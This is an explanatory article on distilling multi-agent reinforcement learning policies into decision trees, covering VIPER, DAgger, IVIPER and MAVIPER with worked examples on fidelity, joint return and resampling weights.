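# Distilling multi-agent reinforcement learning policies into decision trees and programs

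## How a neural policy is copied into a decision tree

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, usually a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Its policy is the rule that determines its next action from what it observes. Most policies today are neural networks with thousands or millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from those parameters why a robot turned left.

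Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents in one environment, such as the traffic lights along a road or a group of drones. The resulting networks are harder to understand than a single agent's, because a person has to understand each network and also how they work together. Distillation can help by training a simpler model, called the student, to reproduce the choices of a trained network, called the expert policy. The student is a small decision tree or a short program. It rarely matches its expert perfectly, and in a team of students, each one has to work with teammates that are also imperfect copies. A larger student can match its expert more closely, but a large enough tree is as hard to read as the network it came from.

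Most tree-based methods for teams extend VIPER, a single-agent algorithm. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced it in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018).

### Teams, returns and critics

The usual mathematical model of a team is a Markov game, which has N agents and a set of states. A state describes everything about the environment at one moment. At each step, agent i receives a private observation, a list of numbers that carries some of the information in the state. All agents then act at the same time, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and all N actions. Each agent also receives a reward. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over an episode, usually with a discount factor γ just below one that shrinks later rewards, giving r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. In a fully cooperative game, the agents share one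 reward and therefore one return.

In cooperative navigation, a common test, three agents move around a plane with three landmarks. The team does well when every landmark has an agent on it and no agents collide. A good move for one agent depends on where the other two are heading.

An agent that observes only part of the state should ideally remember its earlier observations. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, warns that policies that use only the latest observation can do arbitrarily worse than policies with memory, although they do well when that observation reveals nearly all of the state. VIPER's trees have no memory, so the current observation must contain all the information they need to choose an action.

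The value function V(s) is the return an agent can expect from state s onward if every agent follows its policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. The difference V(s) − Q(s, a) is therefore the expected return the agent loses by taking a once instead of following its policy. In a game with several agents, Q takes all their actions as inputs, Q(s, a₁, …, a_N), because the value of one agent's action depends on what the others do. For example, heading for the left landmark is worth much more when a teammate goes right than when the teammate also goes left.

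Q is hard to estimate while a whole team is learning, because teammates keep changing their policies. The same action in the same state starts to have different consequences, and past experience becomes outdated. In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) addressed this with a centralized critic, a network that estimates future return from all agents' observations and actions. Once every action is an input, the probabilities of the next state no longer depend on which policies produced those actions. They also give a toy example of learning without this critic, in which N agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward only if all choices match. The chance that one sampled update points in the right direction shrinks in proportion to 0.5ᴺ.

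The agents use the critic only during training. Afterwards, each agent runs its own policy on its own observation. This is called centralized training with decentralized execution, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the dominant approach for cooperative teams. MADDPG, the algorithm of Lowe and colleagues, is no longer widely used according to Amato, but later methods kept the idea of its critic. Distillation also uses the critic, because its estimates of each action's value are missing from a record of the expert's choices.

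### A policy made of yes-or-no tests

A decision tree policy is a series of tests, each comparing one number in the observation with a threshold. Each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which specifies an action. In cooperative navigation, a tree for one agent might first test whether the agent's landmark is more than 0.1 units to the right. If so, the agent moves right. If not, a second test checks whether the landmark is more than 0.1 units above. If so, the agent moves up, and otherwise it stays still.

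This tree has two tests and three leaves. Its depth, the largest number of tests between the root and a leaf, is two. A tree of depth d has at most 2ᵈ leaves, so depth two allows four and depth ten allows 1,024. The example is a bad policy because the agent will never reach a landmark to its left or below it. Trees are attractive because a reader can spot such a flaw in a few seconds. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) includes a learned tree of the same depth from this game that sends the agent to one of the landmarks.

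Each test in a decision tree involves a single feature, so the boundaries between actions always run parallel to the axes. A rule like "go right if the landmark is further to the right than it is up" compares two features, and a tree can only approximate its diagonal boundary with a staircase of tests, which is one reason trees get big.

Fitting a decision tree is easy with the standard algorithm CART, which takes a table of observations, each labelled with an action. CART finds the feature and threshold that best separate the actions, splits the table there, and repeats the search within each piece until the tree reaches a size limit. The harder part is choosing which situations to include in the table and how often each one should appear.

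### Why recordings of the expert are not enough

The obvious method is behavioural cloning, which records what the expert neural policy observes and does, then fits a tree to the recording. The recording contains only situations the expert gets into. Sooner or later the tree makes a mistake that takes it into a situation the recording does not cover, where it is more likely to make another.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse the student can perform than the expert. Suppose the student disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, an episode lasts T steps, and each step incurs a loss between 0 and 1. The student's total loss can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε, and in some tasks the excess does grow with the square of T. If the errors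 were independent of one another, the excess would be about Tε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, T²ε is 10 and Tε is 0.1.

The effect appeared in experiments with two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, the track floated in space, so a badly steered kart could fall off. A human expert drove the training laps. Adding more of these laps did not improve the student, because they were all alike and contained almost no recoveries from mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The student often got stuck against obstacles because it had no examples of what to do in that position.

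DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, trains a student policy to imitate an expert policy over several rounds. In the first round, the expert acts, and the algorithm fits a student to the recording. From the second round on, the student acts, and the algorithm labels each situation the student reaches, including those its mistakes lead to, with the action the expert would have taken. It adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains the next student on the whole collection. At the end, it returns the student that did best in validation.

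Each round collected one lap of about 1,000 data points, and the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. Mario learned to get unstuck, and covered about 3,000 units of stages that averaged 4,200 to 4,300 units. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes DAgger as behavioural cloning with an interactive loop for collecting data. The loop is tedious for a human expert, who has to keep correcting a bad driver, but a neural network needs only one evaluation per correction, so the method suits distillation very well.

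DAgger also comes with a guarantee, but its strength depends on how easily the expert can recover from a student's mistake. The student's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most about uTε, where ε is now the error on the situations that the successive students visited, and u is the most reward that a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. The racing game allows this kind of recovery because it puts a fallen kart back on the track. If one wrong action forfeits the rest of the episode, u is about as large as T, and the bound again grows with T². In cart-pole, a classic exercise in balancing a pole on a cart, the episode ends when the pole falls.

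### VIPER

Plain DAgger, when it simply counts errors, treats all disagreements with the expert as equally bad. Bastani and colleagues saw that this wastes information, because a trained expert often comes with a Q function from which one can calculate what a mistake would cost. VIPER uses that calculation to decide what a small tree should get right first. Each round has five steps:

1. Run the latest student in the environment for a fixed number of rollouts. In the first round there is no student yet, so the expert acts.
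2. Label every state visited with the expert's action.
3. Add these examples to the ones from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from the collection, choosing each example with a probability proportional to its resampling weight, V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a).
5. Fit a decision tree to the training set with CART.

After M rounds, VIPER has M trees and keeps the one that performs best in validation, which may not be the last.

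The weight in step 4 is the value of following the expert minus the value of the worst available action. If a state has two actions with values 10 and 9.9, the expert picks the better one, so V is 10 and the weight is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1. In another state the values are 10 and 0, so the weight is 10. If each state occurs once in the collection, VIPER draws the second 100 times as often as the first. CART can make only a limited number of splits and chooses those that classify the most examples correctly. The tree will therefore tend to get the second state right, even if that means getting the first wrong, which loses at most 0.1 in value.

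The formula is somewhat crude because it considers the worst action, not the one the tree is likely to confuse with the right one. If three actions are worth 10, 9.9 and 0, the state gets a weight of 10, even if the tree only ever confuses the first two. The exact loss from an error is V(s) − Q(s, a), where a is the action the tree actually takes. But the new tree does not exist yet when the examples are drawn, so the formula uses an upper bound on that loss, which can be computed in advance.

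In the theory behind VIPER, Bastani and colleagues prove that the exact loss from the student's actions, averaged over the states the student visits and multiplied by the episode length T, equals the expert's return minus the student's. They also derive a guarantee like DAgger's, but without the factor u as a separate multiplier. The error term instead includes the effect of critical mistakes, so a student can reduce it by being accurate in the critical states. The guarantee does not strictly cover VIPER, because the proof needs a convex loss function and decision trees do not have one. For trees, the method is a heuristic that has worked well.

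Some training methods produce a policy but no Q function. For these, VIPER replaces the Q value of each action with the logarithm of the probability that the expert gives to that action. States in which the expert gives some action a probability near zero get a large weight, and states in which it gives all actions similar probabilities get a small one. The weight therefore measures the expert's confidence, which may or may not reflect how much the choice of action affects the return.

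The best-known result in the 2018 paper is on the Atari game Pong, played from a few numbers, such as the ball's position and velocity, instead of the screen image. VIPER ran for 80 rounds of 10 rollouts and produced a tree of 769 nodes, counting both tests and leaves. The tree and the neural expert both averaged the maximum score of 21.0 over 50 games. Plain DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to reach the same score. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. On cart-pole, a tree with one test and two leaves achieved a perfect score. The tree for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189, but its 9,757 nodes are too many for a person to read.

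Those tasks are now easy, and newer comparisons are less favorable. *DiPRL* (2026), which uses VIPER as a baseline for a different method, reports that VIPER's trees match the neural expert on cart-pole but score 0.55 against the expert's 0.97 on DoorKey, a small grid world, and 164 against 283 on a spacecraft-landing task. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) distilled seven control policies with a related approach and a maximum tree size of 1,024. Most of the trees came close to their experts, but the half-cheetah tree fell far short, scoring 5,023 against 8,898. On one version of the landing task, the tree outperformed a mediocre expert, scoring 233 against 149.

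### Agreement with the expert and return

A student can resemble its expert in fidelity and in return, but surprisingly often it does so in only one. Fidelity is the share of situations in which the student picks the same action as the expert. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) writes it as (1/|D|) Σ 1[student(x) = expert(x)], where D is a set of situations held back from training and 1[·] is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Return is the reward the student earns when it acts by itself.

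The fidelity score depends on where D comes from. A student can score very well on situations the expert visited and still drift off the track, as the karts did. It can also score well without having learned much if the expert nearly always takes the same action.

Bastani and colleagues construct a case in which fidelity and reward rank students in opposite orders. With numbers filled in, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor and has 30 steps. A hatch in the floor, one place before the left end, is worth 30 points, the right end is worth 29.5, and the left end is worth nothing. The expert walks left and drops through the hatch. One student always walks left, so it agrees with the expert everywhere except at the hatch, which it walks past, and it earns 0. Another student always walks right, so it disagrees with the expert at every step until the last, but it earns 29.5. Choosing between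 the students by fidelity would select the one that earns nothing, and VIPER's weights are meant to prevent this sort of choice.

The corridor is artificial, but a milder version occurs in practice. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a network to keep a simulated power grid running by switching connections at its 14 substations, then distilled it into a tree with 100 leaves. The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, yet it earned 23.3% more reward than the network. It kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, compared with 37 for the network.

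They suggest several reasons. Training had not fully converged, and the network still picked its actions partly at random, while the tree always picks the same action in the same state. The tree also learned only from states in which some line was carrying more than 85% of its limit, so it used its leaves for decisions that mattered. It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from removing the randomness, because the comparison includes only one version of the network. Students should not generally be expected to beat a well-trained expert, but here the tree achieved a good return despite 22% disagreement.

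### Explaining a network or replacing it

Which measure matters more depends on what the tree is for. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2025) draw the usual distinction between interpretability, which comes from a model whose structure people can follow, and explainability, which comes from analysing an opaque model after training. A distilled tree can provide either, by replacing the network or by explaining its decisions while the network continues to act.

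Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, use a decision tree to explain an agent's actions. They distil the agent's behaviour into the tree with DAgger, look up the path of tests that leads to its action in one state, and give that path to a language model, which turns it into an explanation in plain English. One of their environments is a search-and-rescue game with a medic and an engineer. If the engineer's path tests only whether rooms are unexplored, a reader can infer that the engineer is exploring and ignoring the rubble in view.

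They also tested whether the path helped the language model predict the agent's next action, with mixed results. For agents that explored first and were pursuing a long-term goal, the model was right in 95% of 20 sampled states with the path and in 60% with a plain record of states and actions. For agents that cleared rubble first and had a short-term goal, it was right in 40% with the path and 75% with the plain record. Because the tree never acts in this arrangement, it should be judged on whether it agrees with the agent for the right reasons, not on its return.

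The second condition is harder to meet than the first, as the power grid example shows. Dmitruka and Freivalds measured which inputs each policy depended on and found that the network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree relied mainly on which parts of the grid were connected to which. An engineer who used the tree to explain the network would therefore misunderstand how the network decides. This mismatch doesn't matter when the tree itself is the controller, because its tests determine its actions. However, in one scenario the tree briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit, and Dmitruka and Freivalds recommend separate safety filters for any real use.

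Bastani and colleagues intended their trees to replace the neural network, because a tree is simple enough for a computer to prove how it behaves. For a simplified version of Pong, they extracted a tree of 31 nodes that played perfectly in 50 test games. But a logic solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle wobbled and missed the ball. The original network did not fail from that position. They added one test at the top of the tree, ran the solver again, and obtained a proof that the tree never loses, provided the ball moves at or above a minimum speed. The proof applies only to the tree, so it is useful only if the tree runs in place of the network.

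Research on teams has mostly aimed at replacement too. Milani and colleagues judge their trees by performance in the environment because they intend to deploy the trees, not the experts. Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025) take the same view in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*. They point out that this affects training, because students deployed together cannot count on having expert teammates. A student may end up in unfamiliar situations because of a teammate's mistake, even if it has made none itself.

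## Copying each agent separately: IVIPER

The simplest way to turn a team of neural networks into a team of decision trees is to run VIPER once per agent, which is roughly what IVIPER does. Milani and colleagues introduced it together with MAVIPER, a more elaborate method. IVIPER trains each tree with expert teammates, so it does not prepare the tree for the mistakes of other trees.

### The algorithm line by line

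IVIPER needs an expert policy for every agent and, ideally, a centralized critic for each. For agent i, it runs as follows:

1. Create an empty dataset, and let expert i stand in for the student in the first round.
2. Run a fixed number of rollouts in which agent i follows its latest student and every other agent follows its expert.
3. Record each situation as the observations of all N agents, together with the action that each agent's expert chooses there.
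4. Add these records to the ones from earlier rounds.
5. Draw a training set from the collection, choosing each situation with a probability proportional to agent i's resampling weight.
6. Fit a decision tree that predicts expert i's action from agent i's own observation.
7. After M rounds of steps 2 to 6, test the M trees beside the expert teammates and keep the best one.

Only agent i's action needs relabelling in step 3, because the teammates really did take their experts' actions. The other agents' observations and actions are in the dataset only for the critic, which needs them to compute the resampling weight:

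wᵢ(x) = Vᵢ(x) − minₐ Qᵢ(x, a, a*₋ᵢ)

Here x is the observations of all agents, a ranges over agent i's possible actions, and a*₋ᵢ is the list of actions that the other agents' experts choose in x. Vᵢ and Qᵢ are agent i's value functions under the expert policies. The weight is the most that agent i can lose through one bad action if the other agents follow their experts and agent i follows its own from the next step on.

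If the minimum also ran over the teammates' actions, the weight would include the effect of the teammates' mistakes, which agent i's tree cannot prevent. Fixing the teammates' actions also reduces computation. With three agents and five actions each, the critic evaluates 5 actions per situation instead of 5³ = 125 combinations.

Some multi-agent methods have no centralized critic and learn a separate Qᵢ(oᵢ, aᵢ) for each agent from its own observation oᵢ. With these methods, IVIPER uses VIPER's ordinary weight, and the dataset needs only agent i's observations and its expert's actions. The drawback is that two situations that look the same to agent i get the same weight, even if its teammates act differently in them.

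The trees don't depend on each other, so all N can train in parallel. In cooperative navigation, Milani and colleagues used 100 rounds of 50 rollouts with 25 steps each, or 125,000 recorded situations per agent.

### When expert teammates are a fair assumption

IVIPER treats each student's teammates as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that this common approach is exact when the other agents' policies are frozen but wrong when those agents are still learning. IVIPER's experts are frozen, so each student faces a single-agent problem during training.

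Milani and colleagues name two cases in which copying each agent separately is enough. In the first, only one agent on a team needs a readable policy. Its teammates keep their neural networks, so the student acts alongside the same policies it trained with. In the second, the agents do not need to coordinate. In the paper's predator-prey game, for example, the predators have to catch the prey together, but each prey can flee largely by itself.

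If the whole team switches to trees, each tree's teammates are still fixed, but they differ from those in training, so the tree faces a single-agent problem it did not train for. Milani and colleagues warn that IVIPER does not reliably capture coordination in this case, especially when the trees are shallow. A shallow tree has to get some situations wrong, and which mistakes do little harm depends on what the other trees do in those situations.

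### Two targets

Suppose two agents must cover targets A and B in four equally likely situations. The team scores 1 if it covers both targets and 0 otherwise. The table lists agent 1's target, then agent 2's, for the experts and for two pairs of students.

| Situation | Experts | Pair one | Pair two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A, B | A, A |
| 2 | A, B | A, B | A, B |
| 3 | A, B | A, B | A, B |
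| 4 | B, A | A, B | A, A |

Every student agrees with its expert in three of the four situations, a fidelity of 75%. Each student and an expert teammate together also cover both targets in 75% of situations. But when the students are paired with each other, pair one covers both targets every time and pair two only half the time. Both students in pair one are wrong in situation 4, but they simply swap targets, so both targets are still covered.

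Milani and colleagues use two measures that distinguish these pairs. The individual performance ratio is the team's performance with one agent replaced by its student, divided by the performance of the all-expert team. The joint performance ratio is the same, except that every agent on the team is replaced by its student. Any opponents keep their expert policies. All four students have an individual ratio of 0.75, but the joint ratio is 1 for pair one and 0.5 for pair two.

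Either ratio can exceed 1, because it compares results, not actions. The power grid tree of Dmitruka and Freivalds, which earned more than its network, would score 1.23. The ratios also only work if scores are positive and higher is better. If the experts earn −100 and the students −150, the plain ratio is 1.5 even though the students are worse. Milani and colleagues use a relative difference instead for results measured in reward, which can be negative.

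IVIPER has no way to prefer pair one. Agent 1's student is the same in both pairs, so the choice is between two students for agent 2. With the teammate fixed at its expert's choice, the right target is worth 1 and the wrong one 0 in every situation, so all the resampling weights are equal. The test in step 7 doesn't separate the two candidates either, because both score 75% alongside agent 1's expert.

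CART could easily produce the worse student. Suppose agent 2's tree can hold only one test, and the only useful number in its observation separates situations 1 and 4 from 2 and 3. CART will test that number because the expert always plays B in situations 2 and 3, so one leaf is perfectly accurate. The other leaf contains one A and one B. If CART breaks the tie in favour of A, the result is agent 2's student in pair two. A tree with no tests would always play B, which gives pair one.

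Agent 1 could still rescue pair two by playing B in situations 1 and 4, but IVIPER would count B as an error in situation 1, where expert 1 plays A. Chen, Mei and colleagues (2024) point out in *RGMDT* that, in general, converting each policy separately cannot ensure the best joint return, because changing one agent's tree changes which trees are best for the others.

### Why individual losses do not add up

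Bastani and colleagues proved an identity for VIPER that links the loss from each action to the return gap. The identity also holds for a team treated as a single agent that chooses all N actions. The loss in each situation x is then V(x) − Q(x, â₁, …, â_N), where â₁, …, â_N are the students' actions. IVIPER instead considers each student's action combined with the experts' actions for the other agents.

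In situation 4, each student in pair one loses 1 when paired with an expert, but the two students lose nothing when paired with each other. Averaged over the four situations, the individual losses add up to 0.5 for each pair, while the true joint loss is 0 for pair one and 0.5 for pair two.

The opposite discrepancy can also occur. Suppose two robots are at a narrow doorway and their experts both wait for a person to pass. Either robot could step forward alone without any loss, but if both did, they would collide. If stepping forward and waiting are the only actions, the weight is zero for both robots, so IVIPER never trains either tree on this situation. Both trees might then have perfect individual ratios, yet the robots could still collide. Chen and colleagues later tried IVIPER's sampling method in their own algorithm, HYDRAVIPER, and concluded that sampling separately for each agent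 is not enough to produce coordinated behaviour.

Something close to the two-target example happened in physical deception, a game Milani and colleagues used. Two defenders have to cover two targets while an adversary tries to reach the real one, and only the defenders know which one that is. When Milani and colleagues examined which inputs mattered most in depth-four trees from five training runs, they found that both IVIPER defenders relied mainly on the position of the real target. As a team, the defenders covered both targets in only about a third of episodes against a range of adversaries. Their shared focus on the real target also makes it easier for the adversary to identify it.

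### From individual to joint fidelity

Joint fidelity is the share of situations in which every student picks the same action as its expert. The individual fidelities p₁, …, p_N do not determine it, but they do limit it:

p₁ + … + p_N − (N − 1) ≤ joint fidelity ≤ the smallest pᵢ

Student i is wrong in a share 1 − pᵢ of situations. Joint fidelity is lowest when no two students are wrong at the same time, because these shares then add up. The lower limit is therefore 1 minus their sum, or zero if that is negative. Joint fidelity is highest when every error falls in a situation where the least accurate student is also wrong, so the upper limit is the smallest pᵢ. If the errors are independent, joint fidelity is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N.

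| Agents | Fidelity of each | Lowest joint fidelity | Independent errors | Highest joint fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 56% | 75% |
| 3 | 90% | 70% | 73% | 90% |
| 7 | 90% | 30% | 48% | 90% |
| 20 | 90% | 0% | 12% | 90% |

Pair one is at the upper limit of joint fidelity for two agents, and pair two is at the lower limit. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since small trees will often all get the same rare situations wrong. This overlap raises joint fidelity.

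The same problem arises in classification when each item has several labels. *Tree-Based Dynamic Classifier Chains* (2021) notes that predicting each label separately is enough for high average accuracy per label, but predicting the whole set correctly requires their joint distribution. With many labels, almost every predicted set contains at least one error, so the share of fully correct sets can fall to zero. Joint fidelity has the same weakness in large teams.

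The limits apply only if all the fidelities are measured on the same set of situations. IVIPER builds a separate dataset for each agent, from rollouts in which only that agent is a student, so the formula does not apply directly to accuracies measured on these datasets. The student team may also visit situations that none of these datasets contain.

### Why joint return can differ from joint fidelity

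Joint return can be better than you would expect from joint fidelity because many tasks have several good solutions. Pair one has a joint fidelity of 75% but a perfect score, since swapping targets doesn't lower the score. Some errors also hardly matter, for instance when two routes to a landmark are about equally long.

The result can be worse if a mismatch loses more reward than a match earns. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) constructs a two-player cooperative game in which the experts' matching actions earn an average of 2/3 per step and mismatched actions always earn −1. Suppose one student copies its expert perfectly and the other picks the wrong action at random a quarter of the time. Joint fidelity is 75%, but the average reward is 0.75 × 2/3 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, which is 37.5% of what the experts earn.

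Errors can also compound over an episode. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2024) extends the single-agent result to teams and shows that the loss from behavioural cloning can grow with the square of the episode length. IVIPER's rollouts give some protection because they include the states that each student's own mistakes lead to, but they leave out the states that its teammates' mistakes would lead to.

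Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025), in *R2BC*, tried the reverse arrangement with neural students. An expert controls one agent at a time while the teammates run their current learned policies, so the data include the teammates' mistakes and the expert's responses to them. On four simulated tasks for two or three robots, this did as well as or better than cloning a fully coordinated expert team. Results were unreliable when the teammates stood still or moved at random during the demonstrations. The experiment supports training beside imperfect teammates, but it does not directly compare that approach with IVIPER, because the cloned teams had not seen mistakes by themselves or their teammates.

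For agents that see the whole state, Bergerault and colleagues give a loose bound of nε/(1 − γ)² on the return gap, where n is the number of agents, γ is the discount factor and ε is the worst student's error on states the expert team visits. For deterministic policies, ε is twice the share of wrong actions. With three agents, γ = 0.95 and 99% fidelity, ε is 0.02 and the bound is 3 × 0.02 × 400 = 24. At 98% fidelity, the bound is 48, which is more than the largest possible gap of 40, since rewards in their setting lie between −1 and 1.

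## Growing the team's trees together: MAVIPER

MAVIPER, the second algorithm by Milani and colleagues, trains a team's trees together instead of training each tree beside expert teammates. During training, what each tree learns depends partly on what the other trees are likely to predict correctly. After training, each tree acts alone, using only its own agent's observation.

### One round of training

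For a fully cooperative team of N agents, MAVIPER runs as follows:

1. Create one empty dataset for the team, and let the experts stand in for the students in the first round.
2. Run a fixed number of rollouts in which every agent follows its latest student.
3. Record each situation as the observations of all agents, together with the action that each agent's expert would choose there.
4. Add these records to the ones from earlier rounds.
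5. For each agent, draw a separate training set from the shared collection, using resampling weights that allow for teammates' mistakes.
6. Grow all N trees together, one level at a time, and before each new level drop the situations that too few trees would get right.
7. After M rounds of steps 2 to 6, test the M teams and keep the best one.

Step 2 adds situations missing from IVIPER's data. If one tree's mistake sends two agents to the same landmark, the dataset then includes that situation and the experts' responses to it.

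Step 7 compares whole teams, so in the two-target example MAVIPER would keep pair one if any round produced it. But all members of the chosen team come from the same round, so MAVIPER cannot combine a good tree from round 40 with a better partner from round 60.

### Weights that allow for mistakes

IVIPER's resampling weight assumes that the teammates do what their experts would do. MAVIPER's weight averages over everything they could do:

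wᵢ(x) = E[Qᵢ(x, a*ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − minₐ Qᵢ(x, a, a₋ᵢ)]

Here a*ᵢ is the action that agent i's expert takes, and E is the average over the combinations a₋ᵢ of the teammates' actions. For each combination, the bracket is the value of the expert's action minus the value of the worst action.

In the doorway example, suppose a collision reduces the reward by 10. If the teammate waits, a robot loses nothing by stepping forward, so the bracket is 0. If the teammate steps forward, the robot loses 10 by stepping forward and nothing by waiting, so the bracket is 10. The average is 5, whereas IVIPER's weight is 0, so MAVIPER does train on this situation. Zhang (2024) explains in *Advancing Sample Efficiency and Explainability in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the scheme is used because agents should concentrate on states where a good joint action makes a difference.

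The average represents mistakes crudely. Milani and colleagues say it covers all the other agents' actions, which suggests that every combination counts equally. With three agents and five actions each, the two teammates have 25 combinations, only one of which matches what both experts would do. The other 24, including blunders that no trained tree would make, dominate the weight. The latest students could show which mistakes actually happen, but the formula does not use them. The average is also slower to compute because the critic must evaluate every joint action.

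For games with opponents, the paper gives a second formula that averages over the opponents' actions but doesn't specify the teammates' actions. If the teammates' actions are set to the experts' choices, the doorway situation again has a weight of 0. Two of the three games in the experiments have opponents, so this detail matters for reproducing the results.

### One level at a time

MAVIPER grows all the agents' trees level by level rather than finishing one tree before starting the next. It adds one level to agent 1's tree, then one level to agent 2's, and so on through the team, and repeats this until every tree reaches the maximum depth.

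Before adding a level to agent i's tree, MAVIPER predicts which agents' finished trees would match their experts in each situation in agent i's training set. Because the trees are still unfinished, it predicts each agent j's action by following j's partial tree to the leaf that the situation reaches, fitting an ordinary decision tree to the training data at that leaf, and using that tree's output. It drops the situation if fewer than a threshold number of agents are predicted to match their experts. It then uses CART's usual criterion to pick the next tests from the remaining data.

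In all the experiments the threshold was N − 1, where N is the size of the team, so MAVIPER kept a situation if at most one tree got it wrong. The pseudocode doesn't limit the size of the provisional trees. A sensible limit is the number of levels the real tree has left, because an unlimited tree would memorise its data and predict almost no mistakes.

For example, suppose three agents each have a tree limited to one test. Agent 1 goes first, and the table shows eight situations from its training set. The two most useful features are whether agent 1's landmark is free and whether the path there is clear. Its expert also uses other features, so it sometimes acts differently in situations where these two are the same.

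| Situation | Landmark free? | Path clear? | Expert 1 | Provisional trees that are right | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | go | 1, 2, 3 | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | go | 1, 2 | yes |
| 3 | no | no | wait | 1, 3 | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | wait | 1, 2, 3 | yes |
| 5 | no | yes | go | 1 | no |
| 6 | no | yes | go | 1 | no |
| 7 | yes | no | go | 2, 3 | yes |
| 8 | no | yes | wait | 2, 3 | yes |

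On all eight situations, the best single test is whether the path is clear. It gets six right and the landmark test gets five, so agent 1's provisional tree uses the path test. In situations 5 and 6, this tree is right but both teammates' trees are wrong. The threshold requires two correct trees, so the algorithm drops both situations. On the remaining six, the landmark test gets five right and the path test gets four, so agent 1's tree tests whether the landmark is free.

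Agent 1 now matches its expert in five of the eight situations instead of six. But if the other trees turn out as predicted, all three agents will match their experts in situations 1, 7 and 8, whereas with the path test they would have done so only in situations 1 and 4. MAVIPER has accepted lower individual fidelity in exchange for higher joint fidelity. Agent 2's turn is next, and the algorithm uses agent 1's new test to predict what agent 1 will do.

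Fitting all these provisional trees takes time, even though the implementation reuses them instead of fitting a new one for each situation. When Chen and colleagues later timed the methods for their HYDRAVIPER paper, MAVIPER took almost nine times as long as IVIPER in cooperative navigation.

### What the filter gives up

The filter is used because one agent's correct action may help little if the other agents act wrongly. A tree of depth two has only four leaves, so using one for a situation where the other agents will fail leaves one fewer for situations that the team can handle.

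The filter's weakness is that it counts matches and ignores how harmful a mistake would be. Situations 5 and 6 might be the ones in which the agents collide. Step 5 could give them large weights and draw them many times, and step 6 would still delete every copy. Agent 1's tree must still choose an action in those situations. It will now wait in both, where its expert would go, and the procedure does not check whether waiting is safe when two teammates are also wrong. The situations that several trees get wrong at once are likely to include those where coordination is hardest, so the filter can remove the examples that the new weights were meant to emphasise.

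A dropped situation returns to the pool for the next round, but the filter will probably remove it again if the trees are no larger. The filter should remove fewer situations when the trees are deeper, because their provisional versions are more accurate. It therefore removes the most situations when the trees are small enough for people to read.

The filter also doesn't always lead to the better team. In the two-target example, agent 1 always plays A, and agent 2's single test leaves one A and one B together in a leaf. If agent 2's provisional tree breaks the tie in favour of B, both agents are wrong in situation 4, so the filter drops that situation. Every remaining label for agent 2 is then B, and the result is pair one. If the provisional tree breaks the tie in favour of A, at least one agent is right in every situation, so the filter drops nothing and pair two can still result. Only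 the final comparison of teams would then favour pair one, and only if another round had produced it.

The threshold also becomes stricter as teams grow. Suppose each provisional tree is right 90% of the time and errors are independent. With a threshold of N − 1, the filter drops 1% of situations for two agents, 3% for three, 15% for seven and 61% for twenty. Milani and colleagues fixed the threshold in advance and tried only teams of two or three, so a larger team would probably need a different rule. *RGMDT*, by Chen and colleagues, describes earlier tree methods for teams as mostly heuristic, with no guarantee on return, and that description fits MAVIPER well.

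### Three games and two baselines

Milani and colleagues tested the algorithms on three of the particle-world games that Lowe and colleagues had used for MADDPG. Episodes last 25 steps in all three games.

- In cooperative navigation, the score adds up the distance from each landmark to its nearest agent, so lower is better.
- In physical deception, the score is each side's success rate. The defenders succeed if they cover both targets at once, and the adversary succeeds if it reaches the real one. Both sides can succeed in the same episode.
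- In predator-prey, two slow predators chase two faster prey around two obstacles. The score is the number of times a predator touches a prey.

Predator-prey is the hardest of the three for a small tree. Each agent observes 22 or 24 numbers, but a tree of depth two can hold only three tests. Most of the position information is also reduced to signs, such as whether another agent is to the left or right.

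The experts were MADDPG networks. MADDPG suits these games because it trains a separate centralized critic for each agent, so opponents can have conflicting rewards. Each tree method ran ten times with different random seeds at maximum depths of two, four and six, and each result came from 100 episodes. The ten runs copied the same expert, so the confidence intervals include variation from distillation but not from training the neural team.

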